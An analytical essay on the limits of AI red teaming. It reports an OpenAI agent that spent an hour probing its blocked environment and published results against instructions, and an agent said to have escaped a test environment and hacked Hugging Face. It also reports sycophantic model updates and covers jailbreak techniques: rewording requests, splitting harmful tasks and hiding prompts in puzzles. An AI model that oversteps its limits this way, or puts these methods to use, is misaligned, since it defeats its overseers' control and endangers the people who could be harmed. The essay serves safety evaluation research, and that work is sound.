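Sycophancy proved fairly easy to measure once OpenAI tried. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) includes a test that scores a model's replies to a fixed set of messages, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. The latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, a fall of 64%. In early measurements on real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% in those with free users and 75% in those with paying users, so the fixed test gave a reasonable idea of the improvement in actual use. A similar test in April would probably have given OpenAI a measure of sycophancy to weigh against the good ratings.

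### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models not to give instructions for self-harm and to respond supportively to people in distress. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that this training works more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention their intentions, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. This can happen even when the user isn't attempting a jailbreak.

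OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" about the weakness, but gave no date and mentioned no test that had revealed it. It published the post after what it called "heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. Those cases may have exposed the problem, or OpenAI may have known about it earlier. OpenAI could have taken up to about two and a half years to discover the weakness, counting from when the training began in early 2023.

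Some of the testing before GPT-5's release on 7 August covered related problems. One set of test conversations in the GPT-5 card had many turns and resembled real use. More than 400 outside testers also spent over 5,000 hours, or roughly 12 hours each, red-teaming gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers. They prioritised violent attacks, jailbreaks, prompt injection and biological weapons. Someone who confides in a chatbot every evening for a month could easily spend longer with it than the average tester did.

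Microsoft's red team tested the same model for a wider range of harms, including emotional dependence and poor responses in a crisis. More than 70 of its experts took part, and automated tools produced almost a million hostile conversations. The team rated the model highly overall but found that it could do better at recognising and responding to some people in distress. OpenAI said its own tests of earlier models had given similar results. Red teaming had therefore found this weakness before GPT-5 came out, although the card does not connect it with the length of a conversation.

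OpenAI later went back and measured part of what its tests had left out. For OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, it wrote new tests for mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, and for unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT. It then ran them on the default model from 15 August as well as on an updated version from 3 October. The scores give the share of replies that contained nothing against OpenAI's policies:

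| Test | Version of 15 August | Version of 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm, stated intent (existing) | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions (existing) | 80.5% | 89.0% |

OpenAI built all of these tests around cases that its models handled badly, so the August scores do not mean that ChatGPT failed most distressed users. They do show that the weaknesses were already there in August. The August model did much better in the two areas where OpenAI already had a test, perhaps because developers tend to improve what they measure.

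The weakening in long conversations looks like the result of an incomplete fix. OpenAI knew about the harm and had trained its models to avoid it, and the training worked in short exchanges, which are the most common. OpenAI was still working on the problem in 2026, and has noted that a single message may seem harmless when the wider pattern of a conversation is worrying. It tested GPT-5.5 Instant, a later default model, with summaries of earlier warning signs, and reported that its measure of safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% where the user might harm someone else.

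### Requests for poisons and biological weapons

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, notes that the requests seem to have come from real users, not testers. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests were about poisons. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and, according to people familiar with the matter, judged some answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. Users sent similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*.

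The "hundreds" are people who asked, and fewer received dangerous answers. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* reports that the safeguards blocked most of the requests, but some users obtained step-by-step instructions that a person with school-level biology could follow. Even an accurate answer doesn't establish uplift, which is how much better someone does a harmful task with the model than with other available means. Pearl mentions no attack resulting from the answers and suggests that reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots.

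OpenAI had warned that its models might help "people with minimal expertise" to recreate biological threats, so it could not have been surprised that people would ask for such help. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes a 2023 demonstration in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. ChatGPT gave him accurate instructions and suggested which raw materials to buy. A colleague took the unassembled pieces to a White House meeting in a box of test tubes.

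OpenAI also tested extensively for this harm. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute began red-teaming ChatGPT's biological safeguards, including those for GPT-5, in May 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it treated gpt-5-thinking as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a rating that requires extra safeguards. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the rating as a precaution.

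However, the testing did not quite match users' requests. OpenAI considered biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, so it prioritized tests of biological capability and used them as indicators for both. This is a reasonable way to guard against an epidemic, but most of the users asked about poisons, many of which are ordinary chemicals that could kill a person but not cause an epidemic. The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, since some poisons are biological toxins, which OpenAI's testers may have covered.

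The most likely explanation is again an incomplete fix. OpenAI knew about the danger, and its safeguards stopped most requests but not all. It had planned for this, writing in the GPT-5 card that if the model gave harmful help and the filters failed to block it, monitoring would let the company respond before anyone suffered severe harm. The bans are consistent with that plan, but they don't show that it would work against someone who acted quickly.

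OpenAI may also have accepted part of the risk. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relays the Journal's report that employees kept finding problematic answers after release, while executives told staff that the models should not refuse too often because refusals might block health researchers. OpenAI reportedly lowered GPT-5's risk rating that autumn. However, the system card still describes the model as High, even though OpenAI added a section to the card in April 2026, so it is unclear from the public record whether the rating changed.

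Outsiders also cannot tell how quickly OpenAI noticed the dangerous answers. The newspaper report came about a year after the first requests, but that gap shows only how long the public took to find out.

### An agent that published its work

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) is about an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. This agent was designed to work for very long periods without help, and OpenAI had allowed limited, monitored use of it inside the company.

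In one case the agent worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack messaging service. The contest's instructions were to submit results on a public website, and the agent followed those instead. Its environment was supposed to block outside access, but the agent spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and submitted its results. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked.

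OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The agent had revealed a useful training method. It could presumably have published something more sensitive the same way, and OpenAI couldn't have taken that back either.

OpenAI's existing safety tests missed this behaviour, so nobody had found it before staff began using the agent. Those tests suited models that worked for shorter periods and had less time to get round an obstacle. However, the behaviour appeared during an internal evaluation of the agent's research ability, so it did not depend on real users, and a safety test of similar length might well have exposed it too. OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". This is probably true, but a red team need not keep to a fixed set of tests, and OpenAI did not say whether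 one had tested the agent.

After this and other incidents, OpenAI suspended use of the agent. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI then replayed a small number of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old ones, and it judged the missed actions to be low in severity. The replays were an imperfect check because the agent did not necessarily repeat its earlier actions.

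OpenAI gave no dates for the first incident or the suspension. It reported no serious breach in the several weeks after it restored access, but that report covers only this agent. In the same month, according to Business Today, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company.

| Case | Tests before release | How the harm got through | Time from release to discovery |
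|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic update to GPT-4o | Fixed tests, staff trials, safety evaluations and an A/B test, none of which tracked sycophancy | Nobody identified it, though some testers sensed a problem | Three days |
| Safeguards that weaken in long conversations | Tests with many turns and red teaming on distress; no published test of the effect of length | Probably an incomplete fix | Not published; at most about two and a half years |
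| Requests for poisons and biological weapons | Extensive red teaming, with priority given to biology | Probably an incomplete fix, perhaps partly an accepted risk | Not published; the press reported it after about a year |
| Agent that published its work | Safety tests suited to shorter tasks | Nobody found it | Not published |

### Why a list of failures cannot give a success rate

Testers had missed the harm in two of these four cases, but these cases can't show what share of all harms testing finds, because a list of public failures leaves out most of the successes. When a red team finds a weakness and the developer fixes it before release, newspapers have no incident to report.

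Suppose two companies each have five public failures in a year, all of which their red teams had missed. The first company's red team had found another 95 weaknesses, which the company fixed before release. The second company's red team had found only five. The first team caught 95% of the known weaknesses and the second caught half, but the companies' public records look the same.

Lists of incidents have this limitation even when their entries are accurate. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public list of AI incidents and hazards that includes the story about poisons and biological weapons. The AI-written summary in *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026) mentions that users can get past the safeguards but not that the safeguards reportedly blocked most of the requests. This omission is understandable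 in a list of incidents, but readers can't use such entries to work out how often the safeguards succeed.

Such lists also depend on what developers choose to disclose. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called OpenAI's first explanation of the sycophancy problem "relatively thin", but compared the second, which revealed the testers' unease, to a good report on a technical outage. A company that publishes such accounts may look more careless than one that stays silent, so the fact that all four cases come from OpenAI is not evidence that its testing is worse than other developers'.

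Some prevented harms are documented. Before GPT-5's release, two outside groups spent two weeks looking for ways to attack ChatGPT through the other services it connects to, such as email. They reported 47 findings, of which 10 were notable. According to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI responded by changing its safeguards before release and planned further work on the remaining risks. OpenAI did not say how many of the 47 problems it had fixed by then.

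In September 2026 OpenAI withheld a model that, the company said, "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). A decision like this can draw on several kinds of testing, so it doesn't by itself show that red teaming found the problem.

Smaller successes are harder to see. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 partners who used the model before its release. If one of them reported a fault and OpenAI fixed it, the public would probably never hear about it.

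To calculate red teaming's success rate, one would need a developer's complete log of harmful behaviours, including those its testers found before release. For each behaviour, the log would have to record who found it and when, how serious it was, which versions had it, and whether the fix worked. The success rate would be the number that testers found before release divided by the number that anyone had found by a certain date. This rate falls as users discover more, so a fair comparison would give each model the same length of time in use. It would also have to separate serious harms from trivial ones, because many rude replies could otherwise outweigh one set of bomb-making instructions.

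Even a complete log would omit harms that nobody has found yet. Two independent red teams could help estimate how many remain. If one team finds 40 weaknesses and the other finds 30, with 20 on both lists, the second team has found half of what the first one found. If it also found half of all the weaknesses, there are about 60. Together the teams have found 50, which leaves about 10. The real number is probably higher, because a weakness that is hard for one team to find tends to be hard for the other.

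A developer could also train a model to misbehave in known ways and count how many a red team finds. This would give a true success rate, but only for behaviours that someone had thought to plant.

OpenAI's October addendum suggests a cheaper step. Developers could keep old versions of their models, run each new test on them, and publish the results with the original test records. Outsiders could then tell which harms a red team missed and which arose after its tests.

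## Why a finite group of testers cannot list every misuse

The cases so far show that particular tests missed particular harms. A more general argument holds that any red team would miss some, however skilled its members. It concerns misuse, meaning use of a model by a person who intends harm, and it has four premises:

1. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try.
2. The kinds of misuse are open-ended, and testers find those that their languages, trades and instructions suggest.
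3. After release, attackers outnumber the testers and adapt to the safeguards.
4. The system itself changes after the tests.

If these premises are true, no finite group can list every way people will misuse a model. But each premise is open to a serious objection, and these objections limit what we can conclude from the argument.

### Premise 1: there are too many inputs

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each position in a prompt has 100,000 options, so there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible prompts of 20 tokens. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), a paper on software testing, mentions a Google service that generated about 10 trillion test inputs a day. At that rate, trying every 20-token prompt once would take 10^87 days, and many real prompts are much longer.

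Ordinary software has the same problem. A program with 50 independent yes-or-no decisions has about a quadrillion possible routes, so testers run a tiny share of them and predict the results of the rest. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, apply this reasoning to language models. They point out that any such prediction depends on an assumption, which the tests cannot confirm, about how errors are spread across the untested cases.

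However, nearly all of those 10^100 prompts are gibberish, and many of the rest are rewordings of one another. A tester who has asked for a scam email aimed at grandmothers learns little by asking for one aimed at grandfathers. Perhaps a red team only needs to cover each kind of misuse, and there may be only a few hundred kinds.

Software testers have tried something similar with partition testing, in which they divide the possible inputs into groups and test at least one from each. According to Böhme's review, early experiments found that this revealed only slightly more errors than choosing inputs at random, although researchers later identified conditions in which it does better. One difficulty is that a program may handle one input correctly but fail on another in the same group.

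A language model that refuses a harmful request may comply when the request is repeated or reworded. Grok refused to write a fraudulent email for Reuters, then wrote it when a reporter asked again. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites research by Broomfield and colleagues in which safe behaviour did not carry over between prompts with the same meaning but different structures. Testers can group prompts into a manageable list of topics, but one refusal does not show that the model is safe across a whole topic. The number of possible prompts matters less than whether anyone can list the topics, which the next premise addresses.

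### Premise 2: the kinds of misuse are open-ended

New kinds of misuse appear as the world changes. A tester in January cannot ask the model for a scam based on a tax rebate that the government will announce in June. Testers also tend to think of misuses close to their own experience, so they can miss others that are already possible.

Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, note that the more than 50 outside experts who tested GPT-4 came mainly from cybersecurity and from "trust and safety", the work of policing abuse on online platforms. They add that employees who red-team their own company's models may have little linguistic, cultural, historical or legal training. Similarly, social media companies that relied on their own staff to identify harmful posts often underestimated the harms faced by women and minorities. The paper is an essay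 by Microsoft researchers. It makes it plausible that testers' backgrounds limit which harms they find, but it includes no experiment to measure this.

Public events bring in a wider range of people, but the organisers still decide what those people can test. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three such events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They found that the public could only evaluate systems that companies had already built. Like Majumdar and colleagues, they consider prompting alone too narrow, and they want testers to examine the organisation that builds the model as well.

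Replacing people with software does not remove the problem. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (November 2026) reports on three runs of an automated attacker that learned from its results. Attacks aimed at the same harmful behaviour became more alike, and a measure of the spread in their meaning fell by 37% to 39%. The attacks also succeeded more often than at the start, so someone watching only the success rate would have thought the search was improving. Part of the fall in spread came from changes in the attacks' length, and the experiment had no comparison group, so it does not establish the cause.

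### How instructions steer red teamers

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how organisers' instructions influence testers. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words, and some defined harm in detail while others did not define it.

The researchers then ran a simulation that varied the instructions but kept the attacker the same. They started with instructions that Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each set of instructions to name one of three harms (to a person's autonomy, body or mind) at one of three levels of precision. For bodily harm, the broadest version said "physical harm", the next specified loss of life,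 and the most precise added instructions for making a particular poison.

This produced 45 sets of instructions. For each set, an attacker model wrote and refined 100 prompts, which the researchers used against five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model scored each reply out of 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
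|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very precisely | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without / with worked examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without / with a definition of harm | 18.7% / 15.1% |

All four features had a statistically significant effect, and the choice of harm mattered nearly as much as the choice of target model. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model.

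For autonomy and physical harm, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more precise, but for psychological harm the most precise instructions worked best. On the largest target model, GLM-5.2, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions mentioned only physical harm, and about 5% did when they were more specific. An organiser who asked only about the poison might have concluded that the model was well protected against physical harm in general. However, the broad instructions may have led to milder harms, which the success rate counts the same as severe ones.

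The study has important limits as evidence about red teams. The attackers were language models, not people, although the main patterns reappeared with a more capable attacker model. Whether instructions had examples or definitions depended on which of the five original texts they came from, so other differences between those texts could explain part of these effects. Finally, the researchers measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of harm the attacks uncovered.

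The experiment therefore shows that instructions change the success rate, but it supports the premise about kinds of misuse only indirectly. Feffer, Qian and colleagues conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". The best reason to agree is that testers whose instructions mention only psychological harm are unlikely to look for invoice fraud.

### Estimating the kinds that nobody has seen

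Even if there is no limit to the kinds of misuse, new ones might become so rare that missing a few would hardly matter. Testers can check this with a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces the method to his codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next item sampled will be of a kind not yet seen. It divides the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once by the total number of items. Suppose a red team sorts 1,000 successful attacks by kind and finds 60 kinds that appear only once. The chance that the next successful attack will be of an unseen kind is then about 60/1,000, or 6%.

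To see why this works, we can shuffle the 1,000 attacks and look at the last one. It is a new kind of attack only if none of the other 999 are of the same kind. This is true of 60 of the attacks, so the last one would be new 6% of the time. The next attack should be new about as often if it comes from the same source.

The 6% is a share of attacks, which could belong to a few unseen kinds or a great many. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough minimum for the number of unseen kinds by squaring the number of kinds seen once and dividing by twice the number seen exactly twice. If 20 kinds appeared twice, the estimated minimum would be 60²/(2 × 20), or 90. Neither figure measures how serious the unseen kinds are.

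The answer also depends on how the team sorts its attacks. A team that treats all fraud as one kind will have fewer kinds that appear only once than a team that separates romance scams, fake invoices and fake charities. Biologists also have difficulty with classification. Böhme cites a study in which experts judging whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee were right only 60% of the time.

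Böhme brought the method into software testing by treating program behaviours as species. He ran a fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs automatically, on a widely used image-processing library and counted each distinct path through the code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, that chance was below 1 in a million. No input had caused a crash. A first crash would have counted as a new species, so these figures were also estimated upper limits on the chance that the next input would cause one.

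*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) refines the method. A single run of a program can reach many pieces of code for the first time, which inflates the count. In an invented example, this raises the estimate to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one piece of code seen only once, which gives 0.03. A red team could make the same correction for conversations that produce several kinds of harm.

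Researchers have also begun to apply these ideas to language models. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a version of Good–Turing to estimate how many theorems and diseases a model knows beyond those it has already named. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) is closer to red teaming. It develops a limit on the chance of meeting an unseen kind of failure, which developers can recheck as results arrive and use to decide whether to continue testing. The paper also discusses an earlier 2026 study that applied Good–Turing directly to AI evaluation, with the number of tests fixed in advance.

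### Why the estimate fails for different attackers

Good–Turing assumes that future attacks will come from the same source as past ones. Böhme states that his figures cover only the inputs his fuzzer could generate. He compares this limit to a global survey of rainforests that leaves out Madagascar and so misses the many species that live nowhere else.

A red team's 6% is likewise the chance that the same team's next successful attack will be of an unseen kind. Suppose that 30% of successful attacks after release come from people who misuse the model in ways that no tester would try, and that the rest resemble the testers' attacks. The chance that a successful attack is of an unseen kind is then 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 100%, or about 34%. Further testing by the same team could reduce the 6% almost to zero, but the total would still be about 30%, and the team could not learn this from its own records.

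The estimate can fail even within one team if the team changes its approach. About six hours into Böhme's test, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off near 3,000. The fuzzer then found a large new group, and by the end of the week the total was 5,392. A red team that discovers a new style of jailbreak could see a similar jump. Good–Turing still helps to judge whether a particular team has more to find, but it cannot show that a different team would find nothing new.

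### Premise 3: attackers adapt, and there are more of them

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If one in a million tried to misuse it, that would be 500 people a week, more than the roughly 400 outside testers who red-teamed GPT-5's reasoning version before its release. Attackers can also see which requests the released model refuses, change their approach and share what works. Spelda and Stritecky describe research from 2023 in which an automated search found jailbreaks that worked on several different models.

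A developer might reply that a small group of skilled, well-paid testers can stand in for the crowd. Anthropic's tests of its classifiers, which check users' messages and the model's replies and block harmful content, give some evidence on this. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the private test, and Anthropic published the results of a public contest that February.

| | Private test | Public contest, February 2025 |
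|---|---|---|
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | More than 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Duration | About two months | About a week |
| Task | Get answers to 10 forbidden questions with one jailbreak | Pass eight levels, each with a forbidden question |
| Outcome | Nobody succeeded | Four people passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

A universal jailbreak is a single approach that works on all the forbidden questions. It is especially dangerous because whoever finds it can share it with others, who then need little skill to use it.

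The larger group in the public contest found what the smaller private group missed, but group size may not be the reason, because the two tests used different versions of the safeguard. The private test used a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and Anthropic revised it before the contest. The revised version may have been easier to defeat, the larger group may have included better attackers, or the eight levels may have been easier than the original task. The total hours were similar, so a large increase in effort cannot explain the different outcome.

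The comparison therefore can't show how much the size of the crowd mattered. It does show that finding no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of testing one version did not guarantee the same result for the next. Still, only four of the contest's 339 participants passed every level.

Developers can also adapt by studying attacks on the released model and strengthening its safeguards. This can shorten the time a jailbreak works and limit the damage, but it relies on discovering misuse after release, so it doesn't help testers complete their list beforehand.

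### Premise 4: the system changes after testing

A red team tests one version of a system, and later changes can introduce new harms. For example, adding web search to chatbots exposed them to planted propaganda.

Further training can also undo safeguards. Spelda and Stritecky cite experiments by Qi and colleagues in which training on fewer than 100 examples broke a model's safety training and recovered harmful abilities. Training on harmless examples could weaken the safeguards too, so a company that adapts a model for customer service might make it less safe by accident. The risk is greatest for models that anyone can download, but it also applies to commercial models that customers can train further.

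Testing again after every change is good practice where the developer controls the change, although a small change may not need a full red-teaming exercise. But a developer that repeats its old tests will miss the same problems again. When it gives a model access to email, for example, it needs testers who understand email fraud, in addition to its earlier list of forbidden questions. It also cannot retest every private copy of a model that people have downloaded and altered, and the web pages that a chatbot reads may change every day even if the developer does nothing.

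### Safeguards that do not need a complete list

The objections make the problem smaller, but a complete list is still impossible. Grouping prompts leaves new kinds of misuse to discover, Good–Turing estimates cover only attackers who resemble the testers, and retesting covers only changes that the developer knows about.

A developer would need a complete list of misuses only if it had to train its safeguards on each one separately. A filter that detects attempts to obtain money by deception could block a scam email whether the user asked for it directly, as part of a stage play or in a language that none of the testers spoke. The developer would not need to have anticipated these requests, as long as the filter detected the deception in each of them.

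No filter is likely to work perfectly. Spelda and Stritecky cite a mathematical result by Glukhov and colleagues that no general procedure can correctly filter every possible output. But they also acknowledge evidence that classifiers can make jailbreaking harder, and an imperfect filter can prevent a great deal of harm. Some misuse would still escape the filter because no single output reveals it.

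Developers can test whether a safeguard generalises by withholding some kinds of misuse while they build it. For example, they might train a filter on 30 kinds and test it on another 10 that its builders have never seen. Doing well on those 10 would be better evidence that the filter protects against unfamiliar misuse than doing well on another thousand attacks of the original 30 kinds. Ideally, people who speak other languages and work in other trades would supply the withheld examples, since otherwise both sets might have the same gaps.

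The developer would also have to check that the filter still let harmless requests through.

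## Why a harmful use may contain no harmful text

A filter can detect deception only if the text contains some sign of it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for an email to raise money after a flood. The chatbot writes that 400 families have lost their homes, that £20 will buy a family clean water for a week, and that readers can donate through a link. The same email is ordinary fundraising if the sender works for a real charity, but fraud if the sender has invented the charity and the link leads to a page that steals card details.

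Nobody can tell a real charity's email from a swindler's by reading the text. Someone could look the charity up in a public register, but that uses evidence from outside the email, and it wouldn't expose a swindler who used a real charity's name and changed only where the link leads.

A harmful output is text that is dangerous or deceptive in itself, such as a false news story or working instructions for a bomb. A harmful use is something a person does with a model's output that hurts someone. Either can occur without the other. A teacher can put a model-written conspiracy article to good use in a lesson, and a swindler can defraud people with text that is harmless in itself.

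Propaganda is often easier to judge. The claim that someone staged the Sandy Hook shooting is false no matter who publishes it, so NewsGuard's analysts could fact-check the chatbots' articles. But a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true stories and then add a misleading headline.

A red team that scores outputs has no good way to score the charity appeal. If it counts the appeal as a successful attack, it must count every fundraising email, and the developer could improve the score only by making the model refuse to write them. If it doesn't count the appeal, its records will miss the fraud. More testers wouldn't help, because they would see the same harmless email.

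### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that this problem affects most misuse. Whether an output is safe depends on who will use it and how, and an attacker can leave those details out of the request. In phishing, the malicious part is usually a web page or an attachment that the model never receives, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

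They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most questions a terrorist would ask are about ordinary laboratory work, so a model that could never help a terrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. On propaganda, they cite research in which true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false material did. Even a model that never wrote a falsehood could therefore help a propagandist.

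Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as sexual images of children. They originally included sexual images made without a person's consent, but corrected this after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person has consented. They added that a developer may still reasonably block all nude images, since this hinders legitimate users far less than blocking all emails. So the case for a safeguard inside the model also depends on how much legitimate use it would block.

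Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. A model can take account of what users reveal about their intentions. For example, if someone asks for an email to trick pensioners out of their savings, the model can refuse without knowing where the email's link leads.

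Users choose what to reveal to a model. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* that most models refused to write a "phishing email", but that asking for an "email" got past most models' safeguards. Reuters reporters later had a similar experience.

Training models to refuse clear cases is still worthwhile because it stops careless criminals and barely inconveniences honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor do not call such training useless, so they disagree with Cullen less than the two titles suggest. Their argument is strongest for requests like the charity appeal, where an honest user would ask for the same thing.

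### Harmful tasks made of harmless requests

A user can also divide a harmful task into several harmless requests and put the answers together. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its parts can be harmless on their own, and a user could ask for them in unconnected conversations, so a filter that checks one answer at a time might find nothing to block.

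The user needs to know how the parts fit together, so dividing a task is likely to be easier for an experienced attacker than for a novice. GAO's investigators had some of this advantage from their own experience. However, Glukhov and colleagues note that a model might also supply this knowledge.

Red teaming can detect this kind of misuse if the testers judge what they have assembled instead of scoring each answer separately. GAO did this when it checked whether the finished attack plans were viable. After release, a developer may also notice the pattern by looking at all the requests from one account.

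### What the theorems on filtering prove

Glukhov and colleagues have tried to prove mathematically that filters cannot stop all misuse, and they offer two results. The first applies to models that write computer programs. It relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a particular property, such as being malicious. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so, as they acknowledge, it does not strictly apply to real computers. They add that detecting malicious software is still difficult in practice.

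Their second result covers text of limited length and makes three assumptions:

- The model can put its answer into any reversible code that the user describes.
- The user can decode the answer, and the filter has no access to the code.
- If a text is forbidden, so is any coded version that the user can decode.

Suppose a filter allows some texts, including a soup recipe, and blocks others. Some code always exists that turns a blocked text into the soup recipe. The user might know that code, so the filter must block the recipe too. The same is true of every other allowed text, so the filter must block everything or allow everything.

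The proof is valid, but its third assumption is very strict, because it requires the filter to block any text that someone could decode into something forbidden. A developer that accepts a small risk can permit ordinary text such as soup recipes. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models don't always follow complicated instructions correctly, and that attackers usually don't know which outputs a filter permits. They recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, where defenders limit access and monitor users because they can't rule out every attack.

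Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a different limit in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They use time-lock puzzles, which are encrypted messages that anyone can decrypt, but only after a set amount of computation. Their hypothetical model finds such a puzzle hidden in an ordinary-looking prompt, solves it, and carries out the harmful request inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in the time it runs, so it cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues consider this difference in speed realistic because a developer with a filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead.

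A second theorem extends the argument to outputs. It describes a model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from another model's safe ones, even if the filter runs longer than the model. Both theorems assume that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

These theorems show that there could be models that filters cannot make safe, but they don't show that any released chatbot is one. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses which first seemed artificial have led to serious attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from users of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum in 2016. Neither paper estimates how often a filter would fail against real attackers.

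The charity appeal is a simpler problem than the hidden puzzle, though harder in one respect. A filter could solve the puzzle with enough computing time, but no amount of computing would let it determine from the email alone whether the charity exists.

### Measuring what the model adds

Researchers can measure what people manage to do with a chatbot's text instead of judging the text itself. Suppose a swindler who writes poor English sends 1,000 emails and gets two replies. He then asks a chatbot to correct his grammar, sends another 1,000, and gets ten. The chatbot has made him five times as successful without producing anything a red team would call harmful. By contrast, a red team would clearly count it as a success if a chatbot copied out a poison recipe from a library book, but this adds little for someone who already has the book.

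The swindler's gain from using the model is called uplift. A red team that stops at the first harmful text cannot measure uplift, because the testers never attempt the task itself and nobody attempts it without the model for comparison. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticises current red teaming for both omissions. Anthropic made the second criticism when it complained that GAO had no baseline.

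Vaccaro and colleagues propose comparing three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the model by itself, and people using the model. They divide the performance of people with the model by the performance of people without it:

uplift ratio = performance with the model / performance without the model

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If nobody succeeds without the model but somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. Testing the model by itself shows whether the people contributed anything or just passed on its answers.

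In a small trial, an infinite ratio may only mean that the group without the model was unlucky. The ratio also doesn't show the actual success rates, since a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 gives the same ratio as a rise from 10% to 50%.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have to choose a safer task that requires similar skills. The result is only useful if performance on the safe task predicts performance on the dangerous one.

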